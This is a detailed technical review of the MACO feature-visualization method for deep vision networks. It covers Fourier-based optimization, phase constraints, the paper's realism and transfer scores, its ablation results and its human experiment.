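# MACO and the failure of classic feature visualization on deep vision networks

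## How feature visualization works and why it fails on deep networks

Feature visualization is a technique for studying neural networks that process images. A program starts with an image of random noise and alters it step by step until it strongly activates one chosen part of the network. A person then judges from the image what that part responds to. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert published the standard method in *Feature Visualization* (2017), an article in the online journal Distill, and distributed the code in a library called Lucid. Circuits research, which tries to trace the computations inside vision networks, later relied on such images.

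*Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with MAgnitude Constrained Optimization* (Fel, Boissin et al., NeurIPS 2023) reported that the recipe produces unreadable images on large modern classifiers. Its examples are ResNet50V2, a convolutional network with shortcut connections between layers, and ViT, a vision transformer, which cuts an image into patches and passes information between them. The paper's replacement method, MACO, fixes the strength of each level of detail in the image and optimizes only the rest. The paper claims that MACO gives readable images for such networks without a second, image-generating model.

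### Gradient ascent on an image

Training a classifier means adjusting its weights. Feature visualization leaves the weights alone and adjusts the pixels. Write f(x) for the activation of the chosen unit when the network receives image x. The gradient of f with respect to x gives, for every pixel, the direction and rate at which a small change would raise the activation. The program moves the image a little way along it:

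x ← x + η ∂f/∂x

Here η is the step size. Olah and colleagues repeated the step 2,560 times for most of their images. The procedure finds a local maximum at best, so different starting noise can produce a different image.

The unit can be a neuron, a channel or a class output. A convolutional layer applies the same small filter at every position in the image; a neuron is one filter at one position, and a channel is that filter across all positions. A classifier ends with logits, one raw score per class, which the softmax function turns into probabilities. Olah and colleagues got better pictures from logits than from probabilities. The usual explanation is that a class's probability also rises when the scores of all the other classes fall, so the program can raise it without drawing anything that belongs to the class. They also say that softmax may be harder to optimize through.

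Without further constraints, the method raises the activation on deep networks but produces mostly noise. Some trace of what the unit detects tends to appear if the program runs long enough, but the noise still dominates. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 numbers to adjust, and nothing in f requires the result to resemble anything a camera could produce. Adversarial examples are photographs with changes too small to notice that make a classifier give a wrong answer. The noise is closely related to these changes, and much the same gradient steps produce both.

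### Frequency, magnitude and phase

The static consists of high spatial frequencies. The brightness along one row of pixels forms a curve, which a sum of regular waves can reproduce exactly. A wave's frequency is the number of cycles it completes across the image. A wave of frequency 1 goes from light to dark and back once, while a wave of frequency 100 in an image 224 pixels wide makes stripes that repeat every 2.24 pixels. In two dimensions, each wave also has an orientation.

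The Fourier transform F converts the pixels into one complex number re^(iφ) for each wave. The magnitude r is the wave's strength, and the phase φ determines where its crests fall. The inverse transform F⁻¹ adds the waves to recover the original pixels.

In photographs, low frequencies are strong because big shapes and smooth surfaces fill most of the frame, and magnitude falls off roughly as 1/f. Unconstrained gradient ascent produces images whose high frequencies are much too strong for a photograph. Phase carries most of the layout, since an edge appears where the crests of many waves line up.

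### The 2017 recipe

Earlier remedies attacked the noise head on, by penalizing differences between neighbouring pixels or by blurring the image at every step. Both also wipe out genuine edges. Olah and colleagues changed the variables instead. In their Fourier method the program stores a grid z of complex numbers, one per wave, and computes the image from it:

x = F⁻¹(z ⊙ w)

The symbol ⊙ means multiplication entry by entry, and w is a fixed grid of weights, large for low frequencies and small for high ones. Gradient ascent updates z.

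This choice helps because optimizers work best on variables that are uncorrelated and similar in scale, and pixels are neither. Neighbouring pixels in photographs have similar values. If that similarity is the same everywhere in the image, the Fourier coefficients are uncorrelated, and w puts them on a common scale. Colour needs a separate correction because red, green and blue rise and fall together in photographs. Olah and colleagues measured those correlations in the training images and used a matrix to switch to colour axes that vary independently.

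The method's other main part is a set of random transformations. At each step, the program pads the image by 16 pixels, shifts it by up to 16, rescales it by up to 5 percent, rotates it by up to 5 degrees, shifts it again by up to 8 pixels and crops away the padding. The optimization then maximizes the average activation over all such variants, so an image that produces a high activation only at exact pixel positions scores badly.

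This suppresses fine noise in particular because a shift moves high-frequency waves through more of their cycle. In a 224-pixel image, a shift of one pixel moves a wave of frequency 100 through 161 degrees, which nearly reverses it, but moves a wave of frequency 1 by less than 2 degrees. Successive steps therefore push fine patterns tied to exact positions in contradictory directions, and the pushes cancel out. *On Spectral Properties of Gradient-based Explanation Methods* (2025) gives a similar, general result for attribution maps, which mark the pixels that matter to a decision. Its two theorems state that taking a gradient amplifies high-frequency features and that any random perturbation of the input damps them.

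A stronger remedy is a learned prior, which limits the search to images that a generative model can produce, for instance by adjusting the inputs of a generator trained on photographs. The results look realistic even for large networks. Fel and colleagues object that nobody can then separate the classifier's contribution from the generator's. If a unit responds to spotted texture, a good generator might supply a whole leopard. Olah and colleagues raised the same worry in 2017, and it is a fair one if the goal is to learn about the classifier. This is why Fel and colleagues wanted a method with as little prior knowledge as possible. They had a different reason for leaving learned priors out of their benchmark. Their scores might not suit these methods, because any image that a learned prior allows is likely to score well on realism.

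### Why the boost slows fine detail without forbidding it

The weights w change how fast optimization adjusts each frequency, but not which image activates the unit most, because z can grow large enough to offset any small weight. Olah and colleagues acknowledged that high frequencies still form when the gradient consistently pushes for them. They could not tell whether the reparametrization steers the search to a better kind of image or only reaches the usual kind sooner.

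The following numbers are illustrative. Let w = 1/f, which matches the default in Lucent, a PyTorch version of Lucid. The wave of frequency f then has strength z/f in the image. Suppose the gradient with respect to the image is the same size, g, at frequencies 1 and 100.

- **Plain gradient ascent.** By the chain rule the gradient with respect to z is g/f, so z moves by ηg/f and the image by ηg/f². Frequency 1 moves 10,000 times as fast as frequency 100.
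- **An optimizer like Adam.** Adam, which Olah and colleagues used, divides each variable's gradient by its own recent size. Under a steady push z moves by about η per step at every frequency, and the image by η/f. The advantage of frequency 1 shrinks to a factor of about 100.

With the 2017 settings of 2,560 steps at a learning rate of 0.05, a constant gradient moves frequency 100 by a total of 1.28 units. Frequency 1 moves that far in 26 steps. This greatly slows the high frequencies but doesn't limit how large they can eventually grow. If the gradients were equally steady at every frequency, the image would keep the 1/f balance of a photograph. It loses that balance when the low frequencies settle, so that their gradients shrink or change sign from step to step, while the gradients at high frequencies keep pointing in the same direction. Under Adam, the size of a gradient matters much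 less than how long it keeps the same direction.

### What Fel and colleagues found

Their evidence is a comparison of spectra. For each of the 1,000 classes in ImageNet, the standard photograph collection for image classifiers, they used the Fourier method to make an image that maximizes a vision transformer's logit for that class. They then averaged the magnitudes of these images' spectra and compared the result with the mean spectrum of ImageNet photographs on the same scale. The visualizations had much more energy in the middle and high frequencies. They report that they did not see this in older models such as LeNet, a small network from the 1990s for reading digits, or VGG, a convolutional network from 2014.

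The paper suggests that the boost "may" stop working once a model is too deep, so that high frequencies eventually come through. This explanation is a conjecture, although the excess in that one transformer was observed directly.

### Is depth the cause?

VGG, ResNet50V2 and ViT differ in much more than depth. VGG is a plain stack of convolutions, ResNet adds shortcuts, and a transformer mixes patches by attention. Their sizes don't match the pattern of failure, since VGG16 has about 138 million weights, a base-size vision transformer 86 million and ResNet50V2 under 26 million. A proper test of depth would measure the spectrum in networks of one family at several depths, and the paper's main text has no such comparison. Work on style transfer, which repaints one image in the manner of another, gives some reason to suspect architecture. Style transfer also works well with VGG and much worse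 with ResNet, and *Rethinking and Improving the Robustness of Image Style Transfer* traces this more to the architecture than to the learned weights.

Olah and colleagues had already proposed a partial cause for the noise that is unrelated to depth itself. Many convolutional networks shrink the image as they go, either by moving a filter two pixels at a time (a stride of 2) or by keeping only the largest value in each small block (max-pooling). Both leave a regular pattern in the gradient. *Smooth Deep Saliency* (2024) gives an example in which a 2 by 2 filter with the entries 1, 1, 1 and −1 moves across a blank 16 by 16 image two pixels at a time. Each pixel meets exactly one entry, so the gradient of the summed output is −1 on one pixel in every block of four and +1 on the others, which forms a checkerboard even though the image is blank.

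Muzellec, Fel and colleagues (2023) measured this in real networks in *Saliency Strikes Back*, a later paper from the same lab. They followed the gradient backwards through a ResNet50 and recorded its spectrum at every layer. High-frequency power jumped at each downsampling step. An untrained ResNet50 gave a similar curve, so the effect comes from the network's design rather than from training. Replacing the usual downsampling with average-pooling sharply reduced the effect.

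VGG16 showed the same jumps, but its other layers smoothed the gradient again between pooling steps, whereas in ResNet50 the level stayed flat within each block. This could explain why the 2017 recipe works on VGG but not on ResNet. The explanation assumes that gradients taken at photographs, which Muzellec and colleagues studied, resemble gradients taken while optimizing an image.

None of this explains the vision transformer, the only network whose spectrum Fel and colleagues show. Muzellec and colleagues found that its gradients were smoother than those of the convolutional networks, noted that it has no max-pooling, and wrote that a different phenomenon may be at work. One possible cause is that a transformer splits its input into patches. Zhu and Cangelosi (2025), in *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization*, used gradient ascent to make adversarial examples and saw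 a distinct grid in the changes for a vision transformer, which was weak or absent for ResNet50V2. They tentatively attributed the grid to the way a transformer divides its input.

The quality of a visualization also depends on which unit is chosen. *What do Vision Transformers Learn?* (Ghiasi, Kazemi et al., 2022) visualized different parts of the same 12-block transformer. Units in the attention layers (the keys, queries and values) gave high-frequency patterns in both early and late blocks, while units in the feed-forward layers, which have four times as many dimensions, gave readable images throughout. The same network can therefore produce both noise and readable images at the same depth. The paper's explanation is that the narrower layers pack many concepts into each unit. It also found that transformers depend less on high frequencies than convolutional networks do when classifying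 photographs, which makes it more likely that the noise comes from the optimization than that it shows what the model uses.

### Can more transformations rescue the recipe?

Fel and colleagues also state that the Fourier method fails on modern networks no matter how many transformations one adds. The main text compares the method with its usual set of transformations and with none, on one transformer, but shows no results for other numbers or strengths. The size of the usual set is also unclear. They say the 2017 work used at least a dozen transformations on models like VGG, and they use ten from Lucid in their own tests, but the 2017 article lists six operations, including the padding and the crop, and applies them to GoogLeNet.

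*Plug-In Inversion* (Ghiasi, Kazemi and colleagues, 2022) provides contrary evidence. It made recognizable class images from vision transformers using transformations and no learned prior. The most effective addition was a random change to each colour channel's brightness and contrast. A range of other classifiers assigned the images for one transformer, ViT B-32, to the intended class 77.0 percent of the time, against 35.2 percent for images from an older method, DeepDream. On ResMLP, a third type of network, the two methods scored about the same (49.2 and 51.3 percent). This does not refute Fel and colleagues outright, since the method works on pixels and begins with a small, low-resolution image that it enlarges in stages. A low-resolution image cannot hold fine detail, so the staging also restricts frequencies. Still, the results show that hand-made constraints can work on a vision transformer,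 and the MACO benchmark does not include Plug-In Inversion.

Zhu and Cangelosi come closer to a direct test by combining a Fourier parametrization with random transformations on both ResNet50V2 and a vision transformer. They report red-and-black spots for the ladybird class and orange-and-black wings for the monarch butterfly on every network they tried. They describe the transformer's images as "more abstract and diffuse" and report that optimization got harder as models grew. They judged these results by eye and gave no scores. Their formula, as printed, also omits the weights w. Without those weights, the Fourier transform only changes the coordinates, and plain gradient ascent slows no frequency more than another.

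Researchers still use the recipe with adjustments. *Towards Distributed Neural Architectures* (2025) keeps the frequency weights and the colour correction for newer vision models, and adds pixel noise that fades over 2,048 steps. *Naturally Computed Scale Invariance in the Residual Stream of ResNet18* (2025) varies the random shifts by layer, from none in several early blocks to 16 pixels in later ones, because large shifts made the final activations unreliable. The claim that the recipe fails fits the standard settings on the networks that Fel and colleagues tested, where the images also did not significantly help human participants. It is too strong for every residual network or transformer.

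The uncertainty about the cause is not a major problem for MACO, because fixing the magnitudes rules out a surplus of high frequencies whether it comes from depth, pooling or patches.

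## How MACO builds an image

The Fourier method stores a complex number for every wave, so gradient ascent can change both the wave's strength and its position. MACO stores only the phase. Fel and colleagues define the result as the set of phases

φ* = argmax over φ of E_τ[ L( τ( F⁻¹(r e^(iφ)) ) ) ],  where r = E_x[ |F(x)| ]

The formula reads from the inside out. The grid r holds one magnitude per wave, averaged over a large collection of photographs x such as ImageNet. The program gives each magnitude a phase φ, and F⁻¹ turns the waves into pixels. Then τ applies a random transformation, L measures the activation of the chosen unit, and E_τ averages that activation over the possible transformations. The finished image is F⁻¹(r e^(iφ*)).

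### The algorithm

1. Compute r from the photographs. One computation serves for every later image.
2. Draw a random phase for every wave.
3. Build the image from r and the current phases.
4. Add random noise between −0.1 and 0.1 to each pixel, cut out a random crop averaging 25 percent of the image, and resize it for the network.
5. Run the network, read off L, and compute its gradient with respect to the pixels and from there with respect to the phases.
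6. Change the phases to raise L, then return to step 3.

Fel and colleagues ran NAdam, a variant of the Adam optimizer, for 256 steps at a learning rate of 1.0. The 2017 recipe usually uses ten times as many steps.

Many older methods maximize L(x) − λR(x), where R measures how unnatural the image looks and λ is a weight that somebody has to tune. MACO has neither λ nor the frequency boost w. It also halves the number of variables, to about 393,000 phases for a colour image of 512 by 512 pixels, and keeps two of the ten transformations that the paper uses for the Fourier method. Fel and colleagues believe that MACO is the first method to need no explicit regularization. Its formula has no regularization term, though noise and crops also steer the search away from fragile images.

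Step 6 treats high frequencies very differently from the Fourier method. Changing a phase shifts a wave sideways. At a learning rate of 1.0 and under a steady gradient, NAdam changes each phase by about one radian (57 degrees) per step, whatever the frequency. The wave's amplitude stays fixed, so its contribution to any pixel can change by at most twice that amplitude, however many steps follow, whereas the 2017 recipe has no such limit.

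Two libraries implement the method. Xplique, a TensorFlow toolbox from the DEEL project, describes its version in *Modern Feature Visualization (MaCo)*, and Serre Lab's *Horama* is the PyTorch counterpart. Their defaults differ from the paper and from each other:

| Setting | Fel and colleagues | Xplique | Horama (Serre Lab) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps | 256 | 256 | 1,000 |
| Crop size | 25% on average | shrinks from 50% to 5% | 20–25% |
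| Crops per step | not stated | 32 | 6 |
| Noise setting | ±0.1, uniform | 0.08 | 0.1 |
| Image width in pixels | 512 | 512 | 1,000 |

A later Horama release on the package index PyPI adds a "penalty" setting, with a default of 1.0, to its MACO function. The release page doesn't explain what this setting penalizes. Anyone reproducing the published images should therefore set the values by hand.

### Do people recognize objects by phase?

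Fel and colleagues justify the choice by writing that people recognize objects by phase, not magnitude, and cite five studies of signals and vision. Recent work on image generation fits this claim. *NeuralRemaster* (Zeng, Ochoa and colleagues, 2025) keeps the phases of an input image and randomizes its magnitudes. This preserves the image's spatial structure, which the usual practice of corrupting the phases destroys.

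One of the five cited studies partly conflicts with the claim about phase. Guyader and colleagues (2004) subtitled their study "Rapid scene categorization is an amplitude-based process", where amplitude means magnitude. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) repeats the claim and still cites this study in support. The conflict is only partial because categorizing a scene at a glance is a different task from recognizing an object. A beach has long horizontal bands and a forest has many vertical trunks, and the magnitudes differ with that orientation. But ImageNet contains scenes as well as objects, and MACO gives every class the same magnitudes.

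The studies concern human vision, so at best they show that people can interpret an image with average magnitudes. They are not evidence that a classifier ignores magnitude. If a unit responds to a texture that is strong at particular frequencies, MACO's image leaves out part of what activates it.

### An example with four samples

For example, the Fourier transform of a row of four pixels has four entries. The first is the sum of the pixel values, the third measures how strongly they alternate (first minus second plus third minus fourth), and the other two describe a wave that completes one cycle across the row.

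| Signal | Fourier transform | Magnitudes | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0, 0) | (1, 1, 1, 1) | (1, 1, 1, 1) | 1 |
| (0.5, 0.5, −0.5, 0.5) | (1, 1, −1, 1) | (1, 1, 1, 1) | 1 |

The two signals have the same magnitudes and the same energy (the sum of the squared samples). They differ only in the phase of the alternating wave, which is 0 degrees in one and 180 in the other. Yet the first signal is an isolated spike, while the second has equal strength everywhere.

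Suppose MACO's fixed magnitudes are (1, 1, 1, 1) and a unit's activation is a weighted sum of the samples. For a unit with weights (1, 0, 0, 0), the spike gives an activation of 1 and the other signal gives 0.5. For a unit with weights (1, 1, −1, 1), the spike gives 1 and the other signal gives 2. In both cases, the higher activation is the maximum for any signal with this energy, so MACO can reach that maximum by searching only the phases.

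A unit with weights (1, −1, 1, −1) detects alternation, the smallest regular grating. Its best signal at the same energy is (0.5, −0.5, 0.5, −0.5), which gives an activation of 2. That signal has magnitudes (0, 0, 2, 0), which violate the constraint. The highest activation possible under the constraint is 1, and the spike (1, 0, 0, 0) reaches it. MACO could therefore return a single spike as the visualization of a unit that detects stripes.

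The same holds for any unit that computes a weighted sum. MACO's optimum copies the phases of the weight pattern and replaces its magnitudes with the average ones. If the pattern has no energy at a given frequency, the phase at that frequency doesn't affect the activation and keeps its random starting value. Real units don't compute weighted sums of pixels, but filters in the first layer of a convolutional network come close, and many of those are tuned to gratings.

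### What the constraint secures

The fixed magnitudes prevent the image as a whole from having too much fine detail. They also determine the image's energy, so the images for all units have the same overall contrast.

Natural magnitudes don't guarantee that the image resembles a photograph. The starting image has exactly the right magnitudes but random phases, and it looks like cloudy noise. The paper's abstract therefore goes too far in claiming that the constraint ensures that the images "lie in the space of natural images". Xplique's documentation adds "in the Fourier domain", which is more accurate. Realism requires roughly natural magnitudes, but everything else it needs has to come from the network's gradients, helped by the noise and the crops.

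The average spectrum also fits many individual photographs poorly. A picture of clear sky has little fine detail and a picture of fur has a lot, but MACO gives both the same amount. Fel and colleagues concede that an informative visualization may need to depart from the spectrum of natural images, for example to expose a spurious feature that the model relies on. This is a drawback for circuits research, where an odd or unnatural preference may be what a researcher hopes to find.

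#### Crops

MACO fixes the Fourier magnitudes of the whole image, but the network receives crops. In the four-sample example, the full signal (0.5, 0.5, −0.5, 0.5) has equal magnitudes at all frequencies, yet its second half, (−0.5, 0.5), is pure alternation. Phases can therefore concentrate a frequency's energy in one region and cancel it elsewhere. A patch of stripes can form inside a larger picture, which weakens the objection about gratings, but a patch can also contain far more high-frequency energy than a photograph would.

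Resizing the crops also limits the high frequencies that reach the network. If 25 percent refers to the width, the average crop of a 512-pixel image is 128 pixels wide and can hold at most 64 cycles, while a 224-pixel input, a common size for vision transformers, can hold 112. Enlarging the crop therefore leaves the top of the network's frequency range almost empty, and some of MACO's advantage over the Fourier method may come from this rather than from the fixed magnitudes. Horama's default crops are 200 to 250 pixels wide, which mostly removes the effect.

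#### The range of pixel values

The waves can add up to pixel values outside the range that a network accepts, so an implementation has to bring them back into range. Shifting and rescaling all pixels together changes the average brightness and the contrast but keeps the balance between the other frequencies, whereas clipping can change that balance. Clipping (0.5, 0.5, −0.5, 0.5) to values between 0 and 1 gives (0.5, 0.5, 0, 0.5), which changes the frequency magnitudes from (1, 1, 1, 1) to (1.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5).

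Both libraries let users set the range of pixel values, which is −1 to 1 by default in Xplique and −2.5 to 2.5 in Horama. Their documentation doesn't specify how they enforce it. Lucent uses a sigmoid, an S-shaped function that compresses extreme values, for the older recipe. If the MACO libraries do the same, the magnitudes of a saved image only approximately match those of the formula, though the difference is probably small when few pixels are extreme.

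### The transparency map

Visualizations often contain repeated patterns and filler that a viewer may read meaning into. MACO is prone to producing them because it can't leave the background empty without moving the energy elsewhere. Fel and colleagues therefore add a transparency map, which fades the parts of the image that mattered little.

The map needs almost no extra computation. To find the gradient with respect to the phases, the program uses the chain rule:

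∂L/∂φ = (∂L/∂x)(∂x/∂φ)

The first factor on the right shows how strongly each pixel affects the activation, and the program already computes it at every step. The paper's version stores these pixel gradients and averages them over the run. Xplique sums their absolute values, so that positive and negative gradients at one pixel don't cancel. Pixels with a high total stay opaque. This resembles SmoothGrad, an attribution method that averages gradients over noisy copies of one photograph. But MACO's image changes throughout the run, so the map also includes gradients from the early steps, when the image was still mostly noise.

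The way the program picks its crops can distort the transparency map. *Feature Accentuation* (2024), a follow-up by Hamblin and colleagues, notes that the original MACO sampled crops with a bias toward the centre, and samples them uniformly instead. A pixel outside the crop has a gradient of zero at that step, so central pixels collect more gradient over a run even if the network is no more sensitive to the centre than to the edges. A bright middle in the map is therefore weak evidence that the network relies on what is there.

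### Hidden channels, inversion and concepts

L can be any differentiable measure of activation, so the same procedure can visualize more than class outputs. Fel and colleagues used it to visualize channels in blocks 1, 2, 6 and 10 of FlexiViT, a vision transformer that accepts patches of different sizes. They also report "phantom objects" in the class images for an ordinary vision transformer, which they interpret as a sign that the model disregards hue. They attribute this to training, which commonly includes random changes to the images.

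**Feature inversion** records the activations that a reference photograph produces at some layer, then searches for an image that produces similar ones. Information that earlier layers discarded has no influence on the search, so comparing the two pictures gives an idea of what survives. The paper does this for the layer before the output of a vision transformer. MACO complicates the comparison because the new image has average magnitudes instead of the photograph's. A difference in texture or contrast may come from this constraint even if the network kept that information.

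Strict MACO poses a related problem for methods that start with a photograph and exaggerate what a unit responds to in it, because the program would have to replace the photograph's Fourier magnitudes before the first step. *Feature Accentuation*, which presents one such method, compares several ways to represent the image and recommends the Fourier parametrization for most uses.

**Concept visualization** makes images of directions in a network's activation space instead of single units, because one unit often doesn't correspond to one idea. CRAFT, an earlier method by Fel and colleagues, finds these directions. It collects the network's activations for many image crops in a table A and approximates it as a product UW, where U and W have no negative entries. Each row of W is a direction, called a concept, and U records how much of each concept every crop contains. Without negative entries,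 concepts can only add to each other, which tends to split activations into parts. CRAFT also estimates how much each concept matters to the class score and where it appears in a photograph. MACO then makes an image whose activations point as closely as possible along a chosen concept's direction.

The Lens website shows results for a ResNet50V2 on all 1,000 ImageNet classes. It ranks the main concepts in each class by importance and shows a MACO image of each concept next to the crops from real photographs that best match it. It also lists similar concepts from other classes, which can help explain a wrong prediction. Fel and colleagues paired the synthetic images with real crops to reduce confirmation bias. A visitor who takes a MACO image for a dog's ear can check whether the crops show ears too.

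## What the paper measured: realism scores, transfer to other models and a human test

Fel and colleagues used three automatic scores to compare MACO with two older methods, the Fourier method and gradient ascent on plain pixels, both with the ten transformations from Lucid. They computed each score on 500 images that maximize ImageNet class logits, using three networks: FlexiViT, an ordinary vision transformer (ViT) and ResNetV2. The scores work only for class outputs because each compares an image with either photographs of a class or a class label. A later version of the paper added an experiment on people.

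### Two scores for realism

The plausibility score is the distance from a visualization to the nearest real photograph of its class. Write h(x) for the activations that image x produces in the network's intermediate layers. For a visualization x of class k, the score is

min over photographs x′ of class k of ‖h(x) − h(x′)‖

and lower is better. On ViT, MACO scored 1097 and the Fourier method 1817.

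The paper evidently computed these distances from raw activations, because distances between activations scaled to unit length could not exceed 2. Networks with larger activations therefore get larger distances, so ViT's 1097 cannot be compared with ResNetV2's 1248. Raw distances also penalize images that excite the network more strongly than any photograph does, and feature visualization aims to produce such images.

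The second score is the Fréchet inception distance (FID), a standard measure for image generators. It compares two whole collections of images, where plausibility compares one image with a collection. A separate network, Inception v3, turns every image into a list of features. In its usual form the FID is

‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + Tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½)

where μ₁ and Σ₁ are the mean and covariance of the features of the visualizations, and μ₂ and Σ₂ are those of real photographs. Lower is again better. On ViT, MACO scored 241.68 and the Fourier method 257.81.

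| | FlexiViT | ViT | ResNetV2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plausibility, MACO | 1473 | 1097 | 1248 |
| Plausibility, Fourier | 1815 | 1817 | 1837 |
| Plausibility, plain pixels | 1866 | 1920 | 1933 |
| FID, MACO | 230.68 | 241.68 | 312.66 |
| FID, Fourier | 250.25 | 257.81 | 318.15 |
| FID, plain pixels | 247.12 | 268.59 | 346.41 |

MACO has the best value in every column. Its plausibility distance is 19 to 40 percent shorter than the Fourier method's, but its FID is only 2 to 8 percent lower. On FlexiViT, plain pixels have a better FID than the Fourier method.

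The small FID gaps may be unreliable. Inception v3 usually produces 2,048 features per image, and 500 images are too few to estimate a covariance matrix of that size well. Small samples also push the FID upward. The paper reports no error bars, so a lead of 5.5 points on ResNetV2 could be noise. Fel and colleagues also measured only the central 299 by 299 pixels of each 512-pixel image, about a third of its area. MACO's random crops favoured the centre, so the FID covers the region that the method worked on most.

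The paper doesn't report either score for real photographs outside the comparison set. Without that baseline, it is hard to tell how much of the gap between a typical visualization and a real photograph MACO closes.

Both scores measure realism rather than fidelity to the network. An ordinary photograph of a white shark would score extremely well on plausibility but contain no information about how the network recognizes sharks.

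### Recognition by other classifiers

For the transferability score, Fel and colleagues gave the visualizations to six other trained classifiers and counted how often each one predicted the intended class. MACO beat the Fourier method by at least 11 percentage points in all 18 pairings of a visualized network with a second classifier. For example, MobileNet correctly classified 93 percent of the ResNetV2 images made with MACO and 36 percent of those made with the Fourier method.

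| Mean accuracy of the six classifiers | FlexiViT | ViT | ResNetV2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MACO images | 81% | 64% | 91% |
| Fourier images | 40% | 40% | 38% |

The transfer result is the strongest of the automatic results. The differences are large, and they hold for classifiers as different as VGG16 and ConvNeXt. A noisy image that exploits one network's quirks would be unlikely to score highly on six others, so MACO's images probably contain class features that several networks share.

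More realistic images also don't always transfer better. MACO has its worst FID and its smallest FID lead over the Fourier method on ResNetV2, but its images for that model transfer best, so FID captures little of what makes them recognizable.

A high transfer score does not show that a visualization is faithful, for two reasons. First, an image of what all the networks have in common can leave out what is peculiar to the network under study. Suppose a classifier has learned to identify a class by a watermark that appears in many of its training photographs. A faithful visualization would show the watermark, but networks that had not learned the same shortcut would fail to recognize the class, so this useful image would get a low transfer score. Second, the white shark photograph would also pass the transfer test.

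In *VITAL*, Görgün, Schiele and Fischer (2025) later ran a more basic test of whether the visualized network itself assigns the image to the intended class, and MACO's results were much weaker.

### What the ablation shows about the constraint

Fel and colleagues ran an ablation of MACO on FlexiViT, removing parts of the method to find out what each contributes. They also reported the average logit that the images reached. The removals are cumulative, so each MACO row below also lacks the parts removed in the rows above it.

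| FlexiViT | Plausibility | FID | Logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| MACO, complete | 571.68 | 211.0 | 5.12 |
| without the transparency map | 617.9 | 208.1 | 5.05 |
| and without crops | 680.1 | 299.2 | 8.18 |
| and without noise | 707.3 | 324.5 | 11.7 |
| Fourier, complete | 673.3 | 259.0 | 3.22 |
| Fourier, without transformations | 735.9 | 312.5 | 12.4 |

The paper prints the FID changes for crops and noise with a minus sign (−91.1 and −25.3), although the FID rises in both cases. A reader who skims them could conclude that crops and noise make the FID worse.

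The fourth row is important because it shows the effect of the fixed magnitudes alone. Its FID is 324.5, slightly worse than the 312.5 of the Fourier method without transformations, so the constraint alone doesn't produce MACO's gain in FID. Its plausibility score is slightly better, at 707.3 compared with 735.9. Adding noise and crops lowers MACO's FID by 116 points, and the crops account for 91 of them.

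The paper's main argument is that fixing the magnitudes makes visualization work on modern networks. The ablation is consistent with a more modest claim, that the constraint helps mainly in combination with crops. It is also consistent with the possibility that the crops produce most of the improvement by themselves, by limiting the fine detail that reaches the network.

Testing the Fourier method with MACO's crops and noise would help to separate these accounts. According to the paper, the Fourier method benefits less from transformations than MACO does, but the two methods received different transformations. The Fourier method's ten transformations lowered its FID by 53.5 points, and the table doesn't show whether MACO's two would have lowered it by more.

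Because the design is cumulative, the paper measures the contribution of noise only in a version without crops. Noise could contribute more or less in the complete method.

#### Strong activation against realism

Removing crops and noise from MACO raises its images' average logit from 5.12 to 11.7 but worsens both realism scores. Fel and colleagues call this an inherent trade-off and conclude that plausible images don't necessarily maximize the logit. This is a significant concession, because images from the complete version of MACO reach less than half the average logit of those from the stripped version.

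A lower logit isn't necessarily a defect, because very high activations often come from the fragile patterns that noise and crops suppress. The average logit for real photographs would show which of these levels is normal for the network, but the table doesn't include it.

The trade-off is less strict between methods. Complete MACO beats the complete Fourier method on all three measures, and its more realistic images also activate the class more strongly, with a logit of 5.12 against 3.22.

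#### Two loose ends

Removing the transparency map worsens plausibility by 46.2, more than removing noise does (27.1). The paper still concludes that the map does not significantly affect any score, but it reports no significance test for either change.

The ablation's scores also differ from those in the main comparison. Complete MACO on FlexiViT has a plausibility of 571.68 in the ablation and 1473 in the main comparison, and the Fourier method has 673.3 and 1815. MACO's FID is lower in the ablation (211.0 against 230.68), while the Fourier method's is higher (259.0 against 250.25). The paper doesn't explain these differences. Both plausibility values are smaller in the ablation by a factor of about 2.6 or 2.7, which would fit a different choice of layers, but that is a guess. Fel's doctoral thesis, *Sparks of Explainability*, reprints both sets of numbers unchanged. Comparisons are safest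 between values in the same table.

### The human experiment

Fel and colleagues tested whether the images help people understand a network, which realism scores don't measure. They asked people to predict what a network would respond to most strongly, in a task adapted from earlier work on feature visualization.

On each trial, participants saw two copies of a photograph, each with a square covering a different part. In one copy, the square was placed where it lowered the activation of the chosen class most. In the other, it covered an object of a different class or another part of the same object. Participants had to choose the copy that "the machine" favoured, meaning the one with the higher activation. They also saw a grid of four visualizations of the class next to the photographs, except in the control group, where this space was empty.

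The researchers recruited 191 people through Prolific, an online platform for paid studies, in September 2023. They assigned each person at random to one of four groups:

- images from the Fourier method
- MACO images with the transparency map
- MACO images without it
- no visualizations

Each participant judged 19 classes on each of three networks (VGG16, ResNet50 and ViT), for a total of 57 trials. The classes included peacock, Bernese mountain dog, broccoli and computer mouse. Participants received feedback on six practice trials but not on the main trials.

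The analysis left out 17 people who scored significantly below chance, so 174 remained. With 57 two-way choices, that means 21 or fewer correct answers. If all 191 people had guessed, about six would have scored that low. Some of the 17 therefore probably misunderstood the question and picked the less favoured copy.

#### The pilot and the changed task

The original version of the task places the second square where it keeps the activation as high as possible. In a pilot by Fel and colleagues with 42 people, that square often landed on the background, so participants only had to pick the copy in which the main object was visible. Those who saw no visualizations were right in 83 percent of trials, which left little room for visualizations to help. Moving the second square onto another object, or another part of the same object, made the task harder to solve by common sense.

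#### Results

The statistical model predicts the log-odds of a correct answer, log(p / (1 − p)), where p is its probability. It adds one term for the type of visualization and one for the network, and lets baseline accuracy vary between people and between classes. A difference β in log-odds multiplies the odds by e^β. The intervals below use the published standard error of 0.13 and are not corrected for multiple comparisons.

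| Comparison | Difference in log-odds | Odds ratio | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| MACO with the map, against no visualization | 0.69 | 2.0 | 1.5 to 2.6 |
| MACO without the map, against no visualization | 0.92 | 2.5 | 1.9 to 3.2 |
| MACO with the map, against Fourier | 0.43 | 1.5 | 1.2 to 2.0 |
| MACO without the map, against Fourier | 0.66 | 1.9 | 1.5 to 2.5 |

All four differences stayed significant after the paper's correction for multiple comparisons. Under the statistical model, a person who would be right 60 percent of the time without any visualization (odds of 1.5 to 1) would be right about 75 percent of the time with MACO and the map, and 79 percent with MACO alone. This substantial improvement is the best evidence in the paper that MACO's images are useful.

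The transparency map didn't help. The group without it did somewhat better, though not significantly.

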